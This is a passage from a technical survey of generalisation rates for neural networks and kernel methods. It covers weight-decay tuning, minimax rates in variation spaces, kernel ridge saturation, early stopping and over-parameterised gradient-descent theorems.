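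With many inputs, the space contains two different kinds of function. Some vary in only a few directions and can be fairly rough there. A single neuron with unit weights has norm at most 1 for any number of inputs, and Parhi and Nowak show that any function of one weighted sum of the inputs belongs to the space if its profile has two derivatives. Others vary in every direction but are very smooth. For d inputs, Yang and Zhou require smoothness α above (d+3)/2, which is 6.5 for 10 inputs and 51.5 for 100. The space also contains a class that Andrew Barron introduced in 1993, whose members have Fourier transforms that decay quickly. DeVore and colleagues caution that Barron's class becomes harder to belong to as d grows, even though its rates do not get worse.

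N neurons can approximate a function of d inputs with variation norm M to within about M·N^(-(d+3)/(2d)). The exponent (d+3)/(2d) never falls below 1/2, whereas the corresponding exponent for α-smooth functions is α/d, which goes to zero as d grows.

A function in the variation space can have a finite but very large norm. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks*, consider points on a grid in the d-dimensional cube and ask for a function that is at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other. With three grid points along each axis, some labelling requires a norm of at least 3^(d/2), which is 243 for 10 inputs and about 7 × 10^23 for 100. But if a gap of width δ along one coordinate separates the classes, a norm of 2/δ is enough in any dimension. A rate for the variation space is therefore informative only if the target's structure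 keeps its norm moderate.

The variation space also leaves out some functions that such networks approximate well. DeVore and colleagues construct larger spaces with the same approximation rate by giving less weight to neurons whose kink lies near the edge of the input region. The right weighting is different for a ball than for a cube.

### The gap between networks and linear methods

Parhi and Nowak studied the least-squares fit among all functions whose variation, ignoring the linear part, is at most C. Their theorem assumes Gaussian noise of variance σ². Up to log factors and a constant that depends on d, the mean squared error is at most

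C^(2d/(2d+3)) × (σ²/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)).

They also proved that no method can achieve a better exponent of n over this class, so n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)) is the minimax rate. They proved that the worst-case error of linear methods, which include kernel ridge regression at a fixed λ, falls no faster than n^(-3/(d+3)).

| Inputs d | Exponent, networks | Exponent, linear methods (at best) | Data to halve the error, networks | Data to halve the error, linear methods |
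|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.029 | 3.9 times | 22 billion times |

The size of the gap comes from the previous section's point that a linear method's worst error over mixtures equals its worst error over their ingredients. Every function in Parhi and Nowak's class is a mixture of single neurons, each with a linear function added. So the lower bound for linear methods must already hold when f is one neuron plus a linear function, which about 2d numbers describe completely. A kernel method spreads its capacity over all directions in advance, while the network can place a neuron along the one direction that matters.

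With one input, the best network with weight decay is exactly a locally adaptive linear spline, a piecewise linear curve whose breakpoints are chosen to fit the data. Wavelet methods reach the same n^(-4/5) rate. Networks have a large advantage over linear methods only when there are several inputs.

Parhi and Nowak illustrated the gap with small simulations. On a one-dimensional curve that oscillates quickly in some places and slowly in others, a cubic smoothing spline with a large λ flattened the fast part, and one with a small λ fitted the noise in the slow part. A network fitted both parts. With two inputs, a network and a thin-plate spline (a kernel method) both recovered a sum of three Gaussian bumps, but only the network recovered a triangular wave running in a random direction. Parhi and Nowak adjusted λ by hand and compared the fits by eye, so the simulations illustrate the mechanism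 but do not measure the rates.

The bound has two practical limits. Its constant may grow with d in a way the theorem does not specify, so only the exponent avoids the curse of dimensionality. The theorem also caps the norm at C instead of penalising it. A penalty with a suitable λ gives the same fit, but that λ depends on C and the data, and Parhi and Nowak give no formula for it.

### How the noise sets λ

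Yang and Zhou give the formula. They assume the inputs lie in the unit ball and the outputs within a known range, and they clip the network's predictions to that range. The penalised form of their theorem applies to penalties on the weight norm and, through the equivalence above, to ordinary weight decay.

Let f̂ be the network that minimises the average loss plus λ times the weight norm, and write κ for the weight norm. Since f̂ is the minimiser, its objective is no larger than that of any other network g. Substituting y = f + noise and cancelling the squared noise on both sides gives what statisticians call the basic inequality:

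‖f̂ − f‖² + λκ(f̂) ≤ ‖g − f‖² + λκ(g) + (2/n) Σ noise_i × (f̂(x_i) − g(x_i)).

Here ‖·‖² is a function's mean square over the n training inputs. The first two terms on the right measure how well g could do without noise. The last term measures how strongly f̂ − g correlates with the noise, and bounding it is the main part of the proof.

The bound has to hold for every network that training might return, however wide. By the approximation result above, about (M/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) neurons are enough to come within ε of any function with weight norm at most M. For d = 10 and ε equal to 1 per cent of M, that is about 1,200 neurons if the constant is 1. At that accuracy, a network with a million neurons and the same weight norm therefore has roughly as many distinguishable functions as one with 1,200. The logarithm of the covering number is about the same power of M/ε and does not depend on the width.

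Adding up the contributions from all accuracies, Yang and Zhou bound the expected value of the largest possible correlation with the noise. Among functions with norm at most M and root-mean-square size at most δ on the sample, it is about

δ^(3/(d+3)) × M^(d/(d+3)) / √n,

up to a log factor. This is a local complexity bound because it counts only functions of size δ or less. Ignoring that restriction amounts to setting δ = M, and the bound becomes M/√n. In an earlier paper Yang and Zhou had used that cruder bound and obtained only n^(-1/2) for the variation space. The local version is better because f̂ ends up close to g, and small functions cannot follow the noise as well as large ones.

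Suppose for a moment that g equals f, the penalty is negligible and f̂ differs from f by a root-mean-square amount s. The basic inequality then says that s² is at most about the correlation available at size s. As s grows, s² rises much faster than s^(3/(d+3)), so the inequality can hold only up to the point where the two sides meet. Setting δ² equal to the local complexity locates that point:

δ² ≈ M^(2d/(2d+3)) × n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)),

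again up to a log factor. This δ² is the estimation error for networks of norm M.

A penalty, unlike a cap, does not limit the norm of f̂ in advance. Comparing f̂ with the zero function shows only that its norm is at most a constant divided by λ, which is too loose to give the best rate. Yang and Zhou instead choose a target norm R, compute δ for networks of norm R, and set

λ = 8δ²/R.

This choice makes the penalty on a large weight norm exceed the gain from fitting noise. Suppose f̂ has a norm κ̂ larger than R. If g has norm at most R, multiplying f̂ − g by R/κ̂ gives a difference between two networks of norm at most R. If that scaled difference also has size at most δ, its correlation with the noise is at most 2δ² with high probability. Scaling back up by κ̂/R bounds the noise term in the basic inequality by 4δ²κ̂/R, which is half of λκ̂. The penalty on the left of the inequality is λκ̂,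 so at least λκ̂/2 remains after subtracting the noise term. When the scaled difference is larger than δ, a similar argument also uses the squared-error term.

The outcome, with high probability, is

‖f̂ − f‖² + λκ(f̂) ≤ 3(‖g − f‖² + λκ(g)) + 64δ²

for every g with norm at most R. The penalised fit does nearly as well as the best network of norm R, and its own norm ends up of order R without any cap. A further step extends the result from the training inputs to new ones, at the price of a factor of two and another term of order δ².

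### Matching λ to the sample size

If f has variation norm at most 1, then R can stay at 1 as n grows. The approximation error is negligible once the width is at least of order n^(d/(2d+3)), about 400 neurons for 10 inputs and a million examples. The error is then of order δ², and

λ ≈ n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)) log n.

The error bound has the same form as λ, so the two shrink together. With 10 inputs and 100 times more data, both fall about 13.5-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

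If f has smoothness α below (d+3)/2, it usually lies outside the variation space, and no fixed weight norm is enough. Networks of norm R can approximate it with a squared error of about R^(-4α/(d+3−2α)), so R has to grow. Balancing this against δ² gives

R ≈ n^((d+3−2α)/(2d+4α)), λ ≈ n^(-(d+3+2α)/(2d+4α)) log n,

and an error of order n^(-2α/(2α+d)) log n, which is Stone's rate apart from the logarithm. For d = 10 and α = 2, with constants and logs set to 1:

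| n | λ | Weight norm R | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0037 | 19 | 0.072 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00023 | 85 | 0.019 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000014 | 373 | 0.0052 |

Each hundredfold increase in data lowers λ about 16-fold, raises the weight norm about 4.4-fold and lowers the error about 3.7-fold. The factor of 16 is about 4.4 times 3.7 because λ = 8δ²/R. At the balance point the total penalty, λR, has to be about the size of the error. λ therefore falls at the same rate as the error when R is fixed, but has to fall faster when R grows, or the penalty would suppress the larger weights that a closer approximation requires.

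When the loss is summed over the data rather than averaged, the weight on the penalty is nλ. This weight rises as n^(11/28), or about sixfold for each hundredfold increase in data, even though λ itself falls.

The width must be at least of order n^(d/(d+2α)), which is n^(5/7) in this example. In the previous section, the same power gave the best number of weights, about 19,300 at a million examples, and a network with more weights fitted more noise. Here it gives a minimum number of neurons, and the bound is the same for every larger network.

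The formula for λ still contains α, which practitioners don't know, but the lemma behind it also applies when λ is too large. Suppose one always uses the λ for the variation space, n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)) log n. This λ is too large for rougher functions, so the lemma applies with a smaller R and the error exponent is lower. For d = 10, the exponent falls from 0.29 to 0.27 at α = 2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 at α = 1.

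The bound worsens far more when λ is too small than when it is too large. In the variation space with d = 10, if λ is half of 8δ²/R, the proof must use an R about 200 times larger, which raises the noise term about 100-fold. This is the worst case the argument permits and does not describe how trained networks behave.

In these theorems, smoothness beyond (d+3)/2 does not improve the rate, which stays at that of the variation space. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, raise this limit by using powers of the ReLU, max(0, t)^s, and prove the minimax rate n^(-(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1)), up to logs, for the matching variation spaces. With 10 inputs, the exponent rises from 0.57 at s = 1 to 0.60 at s = 2. Their result also allows a wider range of noise distributions. Their penalty differs from the one that weight decay produces, because it measures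 each neuron's input weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their Euclidean length.

### Deeper networks

Zhang and Wang extended the equivalence to deep networks that run many small subnetworks in parallel, each with L layers and a fixed width, and add up their outputs. Because rescaling can move size among all L layers of a subnetwork, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means turns weight decay into a penalty proportional to the sum over subnetworks of |c_j|^(2/L), where c_j is the overall scale of subnetwork j.

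When L = 2, this penalty is again the sum of absolute values. It favours sparsity more strongly as the number of layers grows. Splitting a scale of 1 evenly among four subnetworks leaves the penalty unchanged when L = 2, doubles it when L = 4 and roughly triples it when L = 10. Weight decay therefore sets most subnetworks to zero, and the covering number does not depend on the total number of subnetworks.

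Their theorem covers functions of uneven smoothness, the Besov classes of the previous section. Suzuki's earlier result for those classes required the width, depth and sparsity of the network to match the smoothness of f. Zhang and Wang's requires only enough subnetworks and a well-chosen weight decay, so a single architecture works for functions of different smoothness. Their error bound has two terms. The first approaches the minimax rate as L grows, and the second does not shrink with n but falls exponentially with L. Taking L of order log n makes the second term negligible.

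For functions of one input whose second derivative has bounded total variation, the minimax exponent is 0.857 and linear methods cannot exceed 0.833. The exponent in Zhang and Wang's bound is 0.46 at depth L = 4, 0.71 at L = 10 and 0.83 at L = 50, and it exceeds the linear limit only beyond 62 layers. The theorem separates deep networks from kernels in principle, but it does not establish an advantage at ordinary depths.

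Zhang and Wang's simulations gave more favourable results than their bound. On two one-dimensional curves of uneven smoothness, averaged over ten repetitions, the parallel network's error followed nearly the same trend as the errors of wavelets and trend filtering, two methods known to be optimal for such curves. Only a few subnetworks stayed active. An ordinary fully connected network with weight decay behaved more like a smoothing spline and did not adapt to the uneven smoothness. Zhang and Wang do not know whether their theorem extends to ordinary networks, and they give no formula for λ.

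For general deep networks the norm-based rates are slower. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the norm budget K as a continuous measure of capacity and balances an approximation error K^(-γ) against an estimation error K/√n. The best budget is K = n^(1/(2(γ+1))), and the error falls as n^(-γ/(2(γ+1))), which is no faster than n^(-1/2) for any γ. The estimation term is the cruder, non-local kind that Yang and Zhou improved on for one hidden layer. Extending their improvement to deep over-parameterised networks remains largely an open problem.

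### The assumption of a global minimiser

Every theorem in this section describes the network that minimises the penalised objective over all possible weights. Parhi and Nowak say so, and Yang and Zhou define their estimator that way. The objective is not convex in the weights, so training may stop at weights that don't minimise it.

Part of the argument still holds at a local minimum that is not global. Rescaling a neuron changes only the penalty, so at any local minimum of the weight-decay objective each neuron must have |a| = ‖w‖. Half the sum of squares then equals the weight norm, so weight decay still acts as a weight-norm penalty. The rate is harder to prove there, because the basic inequality compares f̂ with every other network, including those far away.

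If training ends with the penalised objective within ε of its minimum, the right-hand side of the basic inequality gains a term ε, and the final bound grows by only a constant times ε. To keep the rate for d = 10 and α = 2 with a million examples, ε can be at most of order 0.02. A low training loss alone does not guarantee this, because a network can fit the data closely with weights far larger than necessary.

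The bounds above do not show whether gradient descent finds such solutions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) follows training with weight decay step by step, but it can conclude that the optimisation error is small only if the weights come near a global minimiser. Parhi and Nowak mention greedy algorithms, which build the fit in steps, as another way to compute the estimator, but practitioners do not train networks this way.

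## Kernel methods and networks trained by gradient descent

To prove a rate for the trained network, the analysis has to follow gradient descent from its random start. Showing that the training loss gets close to its minimum is not enough, because Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak proved in 2021 that over-parameterised networks can reach a near-minimal loss and still miss the optimal rate. The theory is most complete for very wide networks whose weights barely move, because training them is almost the same as fitting a kernel method.

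### The neural tangent kernel

Let w₀ be the starting weights of a network. If training changes them only slightly,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σ_j g_j(x) × (change in weight j),

where g_j(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to weight j at the start. The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes, so fitting it is least squares over the fixed features g_j. The fit depends on these features only through the neural tangent kernel,

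k(x, x′) = Σ_j g_j(x) g_j(x′),

which measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the prediction at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide. Lee and colleagues showed a year later that a sufficiently wide finite network stays close to its linear approximation.

Width matters because many small changes to neurons add up. Suppose the output is the sum of N neurons divided by √N, and each neuron shifts by 1/√N in a helpful direction. The output then changes by N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. With a million neurons, each shifts by only 0.001, too little to alter its feature much.

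The kernel is simple for a ReLU network with one hidden layer when inputs have length 1 and only the input weights are trained. A neuron's feature is then the input when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so k(x, x′) is x·x′ times the share of neurons active on both inputs. For random neurons and inputs at an angle θ, that share is (π − θ)/(2π). The kernel equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for inputs at right angles.

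A penalty of λ times the squared distance of the weights from w₀ turns the linearised fit into kernel ridge regression with kernel k, provided the network's output is zero at the start. Ordinary weight decay differs because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than w₀.

### Capacity, source and the best λ

A kernel has eigenfunctions e_1, e_2, and so on, which are patterns over the inputs that are uncorrelated under the input distribution. Each has an eigenvalue, μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ …, which gives the weight that the kernel puts on that pattern. Write the target as f = Σ f_i e_i. Two exponents then determine the rate:

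- The capacity exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the eigenvalues fall: μ_i ≈ i^(-1/β). A small β means that the kernel concentrates on few patterns.
- The source exponent s describes how well the target fits the kernel. It is defined by the condition that Σ f_i²/μ_i^s is finite. With s = 1, the target has a finite ridge penalty. A larger s means that the target relies more heavily on the patterns the kernel favours.

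The letter s stood for a kernel's smoothness in Bach's example in the first section. From here on it is the source exponent.

Kernel ridge regression multiplies the coefficient in direction i by about μ_i/(μ_i + λ). The squared error from this shrinkage is

Σ (λ/(μ_i + λ))² f_i²,

which is at most a constant times λ^s when s is no more than 2. The noise error is σ²/n times the sum of the squared multipliers. Directions with μ_i well above λ have multipliers near 1 and the rest have multipliers near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ, which is λ^(-β). The total is therefore about

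λ^s + λ^(-β)/n,

and the two terms are equal when

λ ≈ n^(-1/(s+β)), with excess risk of about n^(-s/(s+β)).

This is the balance from the first section with a = s and b = β. The worked table there applies to a target with s = 1 and a kernel with β = 1/2. With a thousand examples, the best λ is of order 0.01 and leaves about ten directions free.

Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) proved that this rate is minimax for s between 1 and 2. Later work extended the result to s below 1 under an additional condition on the kernel. For a kernel of smoothness m and a target of smoothness α on d inputs, β = d/(2m) and s = α/m. Substituting these values gives Stone's rate, as in Bach's example.

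For the tangent kernel of a shallow ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, β = (d−1)/d. With s = 1 this gives the rate n^(-d/(2d−1)), which Hu and colleagues (2021) proved for shallow networks and Suh and colleagues (2022) for deep ones. The exponent is 0.53 for d = 10 and never falls below 1/2, but the assumption s = 1 requires the target function to have about d/2 derivatives, or 50 for d = 100.

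### Saturation

When s is above 2, the shrinkage error of ridge regression stops improving as the target gets smoother. Even a target that consists only of the top eigenfunction loses a share λ/(μ_1 + λ) of its coefficient, which adds about λ² to the squared error. Balancing λ² against λ^(-β)/n gives an error rate of n^(-2/(2+β)) at best.

| Source exponent s (β = 1/2) | Best λ for ridge falls as | Ridge error exponent | Best possible exponent |
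|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | n^(-0.80) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | n^(-0.67) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | n^(-0.40) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | n^(-0.40) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | n^(-0.40) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

*On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) proved this limit, which statisticians had conjectured for decades. The proof assumes that the noise does not vanish and the kernel is continuous, and it covers any schedule for λ that goes to zero. For every fixed non-zero target with s of at least 2, the error is then at least a constant times n^(-2/(2+β)) with high probability once n is large. Unlike a minimax lower bound, this bound holds for each such target separately, including the easiest.

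Saturation starts at a smaller s when the input dimension d grows with the sample size n. In *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) study inputs on a sphere, with n of order d^γ. They show that ridge regression is optimal for s up to 1, but that for every s above 1 it is suboptimal in some ranges of γ, even with the best λ.

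A rough calculation shows how ridge regression can saturate in high dimensions. On a high-dimensional sphere the eigenvalues come in blocks. The constant function has an eigenvalue of about 1, the d linear functions have eigenvalues of about 1/d, and higher degrees come in larger blocks with smaller eigenvalues. Suppose s = 2, d = 100 and n = 1,000, with all constants equal to 1. Keeping the constant part in full and dropping everything else would give an error of about 1/n + 1/d², or 0.0011. Ridge regression with a small λ fits noise in the 100 linear directions, while a large λ shrinks the constant part. The best λ is about 0.06 and gives an error of about 0.007. With a fixed input dimension and smoothly falling eigenvalues, ridge regression would not saturate on the same target.

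### Data without noise

Without noise, the term λ^(-β)/n disappears and only the shrinkage error remains, so λ can go to zero much faster. *A Duality Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression in the Noiseless Regime* (Long, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies this case because simulations, such as those that solve differential equations, produce data with negligible noise.

Their bound on the squared error is a constant times λ^min(s,2). It holds when n exceeds the number of directions that λ barely shrinks, about λ^(-β), by a log factor. The smallest such λ, about n^(-1/β), gives an error of about n^(-min(s,2)/β). For β = 1/2 and s = 1 that is n^(-2), compared with n^(-2/3) for noisy data. With 1,000 examples, and constants and log factors set to 1, the errors are 0.000001 and 0.01. For s of at least 1, any smaller λ gives the same guarantee, including λ = 0, which fits the data exactly. If the eigenvalues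 fall exponentially, the error also falls exponentially in n, up to log factors in the exponent.

The lower bound holds because, for any n inputs, some nonzero combination of the first n+1 eigenfunctions is zero at all of them. This function and its negative give the same noiseless data, so any method's worst-case error is at least μ_(n+1)^s, or about n^(-s/β). Ridge regression matches this rate up to log factors for s up to 2. For larger s its rate stops improving, as it does with noise.

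Fitting the data exactly is harmful when the outputs are noisy. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that kernel interpolation does not generalise when the number of input variables is fixed. The same applies to a wide network in the tangent-kernel regime if it is trained until it fits the noise.

### Stopping time as regularisation

Gradient descent on the linearised network starts from zero weight changes and fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. After a training time t, meaning the step size times the number of steps, the share of direction i that it has fitted is

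1 − exp(−μ_i t),

while the share for ridge regression is μ_i/(μ_i + λ). Directions with μ_i well above 1/t are almost completely fitted, and those well below it are barely touched. With λ = 1/t, the two methods therefore draw the line in the same place. Take a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, so that t = 100, and compare with λ = 0.01:

| Eigenvalue | Share fitted by gradient descent | Share fitted by ridge |
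|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Ridge regression and gradient descent treat the weak directions alike, but ridge regression still leaves out 1 per cent of the strongest direction, whereas gradient descent leaves out practically nothing. Gradient descent therefore does not saturate. Its shrinkage error is of order t^(-s) for every s, and its noise error is of order t^β/n. The best stopping time grows as n^(1/(s+β)), and the error falls as n^(-s/(s+β)) however large s is. For β = 1/2 and s = 1, the best training time is 100 times longer with a thousand times more data.

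Several groups have extended these rates to networks. Nitanda and Suzuki (2021) proved minimax rates for averaged stochastic gradient descent on a shallow network in the tangent-kernel regime, without specifying how wide the network must be. Nguyen and Mücke (2024) gave bounds for early-stopped gradient descent and specified the required width. The best stopping time depends on s and β, so using it in practice requires a data-driven stopping rule.

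Early stopping also regularises classifiers trained with the logistic loss, where the exponential formula above does not apply. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies a linear classifier for two Gaussian clusters with some labels flipped at random. With at least as many input features as examples, a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, and the weights grow without limit as training continues. Buna and colleagues stop training when the weight vector is four times as long as the ideal one, which requires knowing the ideal weights.

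If the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as i^(-1/β), the stopped classifier's excess error falls as n^(-1/(1+β)), which is the kernel rate for s = 1, and no classifier can achieve a faster rate. When d is about n log n, any linear rule that fits every training label has an excess error of at least about 1/log n. Halving that bound would require going from a thousand examples to a million, whereas an error that falls as n^(-2/3) halves with 2.8 times as much data. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 inputs and 10 per cent of labels flipped, the excess error first fell during training and then rose.

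### Deep networks with all weights trained

The tangent-kernel results define the target's smoothness through the kernel. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, Kohler (2025) instead uses ordinary smoothness α and analyses a finite network directly. Gradient descent trains all the weights on an objective with no penalty.

The network runs K small fully connected subnetworks in parallel and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by an output weight. The subnetworks use the logistic activation, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and their depth and width depend on α and d but not on n. The output weights start at zero. The inner weights start at random between fixed limits, and the weights on the inputs start at random between −A and A, where

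A ≈ n^(1/(2α+d)) log n.

Training takes a number of steps proportional to K³/log n, with a step size proportional to 1/(nK³). If α is at least 1/2, the expected excess risk is then at most a constant times n^(-2α/(2α+d)+ε) for any ε > 0, which is Stone's rate except for the ε. Earlier results of this kind reached this rate only for α = 1/2.

The proof controls all three sources of error together:

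- **Estimation error.** The step size times the number of steps is about 1/(n log n), and the whole weight vector moves no further than a constant times the square root of that. At a million examples the distance is about 0.0003, if the constant is 1. The weights therefore stay within roughly their starting limits, which bounds the derivatives of the network and hence its covering number.
- **Approximation error.** Kohler shows that networks with weights inside those limits can approximate any α-smooth function well enough.
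- **Optimisation error.** At each step he replaces the network by its linear approximation around the current weights. The loss of that approximation is convex, so the standard analysis of gradient descent shows that training does nearly as well as any good network close to the starting point.

The argument works because such a network exists close to the starting weights. Among a huge number of random subnetworks, some have almost the right inner weights by chance. There are many copies of each useful one, so tiny output weights are enough to combine them. But all the weights of a subnetwork have to be right at once, and the probability of that is a very high power of 1/n, so K has to be enormous. For a function of one input with α = 2, the theorem requires K to grow faster than n^10,706. In *Statistically guided deep learning*, part of the same line of work, Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) acknowledge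 that K and the number of steps are too large for anyone to compute the estimate.

Here A, the range of the initial input weights, controls the balance between estimation error and approximation error. A logistic neuron with input weight A changes from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 1/A, so a larger A lets the network represent finer detail but also fit more noise. Kohler and Krzyżak's bound has an estimation error of about A^d/n, and the squared approximation error is about A^(-2α) up to logs. The two are equal at A = n^(1/(2α+d)), which is also the number of cells per side in the weight-counting proofs.

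Kohler and Krzyżak also show that the range of the initial weights matters for networks small enough to train. On a one-dimensional problem with 100 examples, networks that started from the usual small random weights (the Glorot and He schemes) fitted a constant function. When the initial input weights were drawn between −1,000 and 1,000, the inner weights between −20 and 20, and the output weights set to zero, the fits followed the regression function.

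### Pruned networks and dependent data

Two papers extend this theorem. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) replaces the parallel subnetworks with a fully connected network. Before training, each neuron beyond the first hidden layer keeps only a fixed number of randomly chosen incoming connections, and the others are permanently set to zero. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) keeps Kohler's parallel network but drops the assumption that the examples are independent. Both papers initialise the weights as Kohler does.

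| Setting | Step size | Number of steps | Error bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data, parallel subnetworks | 1/(nK³) | K³/log n | n^(-2α/(2α+d)+ε) |
| Independent data, pruned network of depth L | at most 1/n, set by line search | until the step sizes add up to 1 | n^(-2α/(2α+d)) × (log n)^(4dL+3) |
| Dependent data, parallel subnetworks | 1/(K^(3/2) log n) | K^(3/2)/log n | n^(-2α/(2α+d)+ε) |

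For the pruned network, the line search starts from a step size of 1/n and halves it until the step lowers the training loss by a set amount. A power of log n replaces the ε in the exponent, but that power is large. With d = 10 and α = 2, the depth must be at least 4, which makes the factor (log n)^163. If the constant is 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10^2,100. The theorem also covers inputs that lie very close to a surface of dimension d*, in which case d* replaces d in the power of n.

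The simulations in the pruning paper test the effect of stopping time. With 100 examples and one input variable, the researchers stopped training when the step sizes added up to various totals between 0.1 and 1. The median error over 50 data sets was 0.0095 at a total of 0.1, 0.0065 at 0.5 and 0.0086 at 1. One expects this fall and rise from a smoothing parameter, but the differences were about as large as the spread between data sets, which was 0.002 to 0.004.

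When the researchers chose A and the stopping time on held-out data, the pruned network had a median error of 0.0086 in the noisier setting. Ordinary networks with three and five hidden layers had errors of 0.0136 and 0.0146, and a smoothing spline had an error of 0.0076. With 400 examples, all four errors were between 0.0033 and 0.0039. The experiment supports the estimator but does not test the theorem, because the networks had 2,000 neurons per layer, far fewer than the theorem requires, and the target jumps at one point, which violates the smoothness assumption.

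With dependent data, the main assumption is that the dependence between examples fades exponentially with their distance in the sequence (exponential β-mixing, where β is unrelated to the capacity exponent β). A simple case is a series in which each value is 1/√2 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Under this assumption, examples far enough apart are almost independent, so the effective sample size shrinks only by log factors, which the ε in the exponent absorbs. The theorem measures error on a new example that must be independent of the training sequence, so it does not cover forecasting the next value of a series.

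### Low-degree polynomials

*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) obtains a sharper rate for a narrower class of targets. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree q. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, plus a trained term that depends on which neurons are active when training starts. Without that term, the tangent kernel would give zero weight to odd degrees from 3 upwards, so the network could not learn a cubic target.

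After n examples, with n at least of order d^(2q), the excess risk is about d^q/n. There are roughly d^q independent polynomials of degree up to q, so the bound has the same form as the error σ²d/n of ordinary least squares on d features. No method can do better over a kernel class with that many dimensions. Earlier guarantees for networks required about d^q/ε² examples to reach an error of ε, while this one requires about d^q/ε. For quadratic targets of 20 inputs and an error of 0.001, the requirement falls from 400 million examples to 400,000, up to constants.

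The fast rate comes from the projection, which keeps the fitted function in a subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, with the dimension matched to the polynomials of degree q. The kernel matrix depends only on the inputs, so when q is known the outputs don't affect which directions are kept. This makes the method closer to a kernel method with a sharp cut-off in place of ridge shrinkage, although Yang and Li call it feature learning and say that it goes beyond the tangent-kernel limit. When q is unknown, a separate algorithm estimates it from the data and reaches the same rate.

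### Weight decay during training

None of these theorems includes weight decay. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* includes it for a broad family of deep networks with skip connections, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Gradient descent starts from almost any point far enough from zero, with a step size small enough for the penalised loss to fall. The weight-decay strength λ must be below 1/(2ρ), where ρ limits how strongly the loss gradient can push the weights away from zero. This condition does not involve the noise or any balance between approximation and estimation error, so it gives no rule for changing λ with the sample size n.

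The result assumes that the set of weights with zero training loss separates the starting point from a small region around zero. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the small step size η prevents them from jumping over this set, so at some point they must come close to it. While they stay close, the training loss is of order η².

The separation assumption is very strong and, as stated, almost never holds with two or more noisy examples. Fitting n noisy outputs exactly imposes n equations, so for almost every set of outputs the zero-loss weights form a set with n fewer dimensions than the weight space. A barrier can have at most one dimension fewer than the weight space.

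Even where it holds, the bound gives no rate for noisy data. The proof divides the input space into one cell per example and compares the network with the function that predicts each example's output throughout its cell. That function copies the noise in the outputs, which adds at least 6σ² to the bound however large n becomes.

### Learned or random features

Kohler trains every weight, but he remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. The paper on dependent data describes the training of inner weights as "not important" for results of this kind. In the tangent-kernel theorems, the features are fixed by construction.

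With random inner weights, squared loss and a preset number of steps, training is a linear method apart from the clipping of extreme values, so the lower bound for linear methods applies to it. Linear methods can reach Stone's rate for smooth functions, which is why these proofs can obtain it with random features. The theorems cannot explain the faster rates for targets in the variation space, or for many compositions of simple functions, because linear methods cannot reach those rates.

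Whether gradient descent can reach those faster rates is largely open. Kohler lists the extension to chains of simple functions as an unsolved problem. Kohler and colleagues add that no such result is known unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

Mean-field theory can describe networks whose features change during training. It models how the distribution of neurons in a very wide network evolves, but researchers have worked it out mainly for shallow networks. They have also proved that gradient methods learn useful features for special targets, such as polynomials of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Yang and Li note that the work on learning polynomials largely lacks sharp bounds on the excess risk.

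## Exact learning curves in solvable models

The theorems above give upper bounds on the excess risk, usually with an unspecified constant, so they do not determine the error at a particular n. The true curve may rise for a while before it falls, even when the bound is smooth. In a few simplified models, researchers can calculate the curve itself, but they need a complete description of the data. In all the models below, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the outputs come from a known type of function plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

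### Double descent in least squares

The simplest case is linear regression on d inputs. The output is θ·x plus noise, where θ is a list of d unknown coefficients, and the excess risk R is the sum of the squared errors in the fitted coefficients. When n is larger than d, least squares without a penalty has a single solution. Errors in the other coefficients act as extra noise in the estimate of any one of them, so each coefficient has an error variance of about (σ² + R)/n. Adding up d coefficients gives

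R = d(σ² + R)/n, and hence R = σ²d/(n − d).

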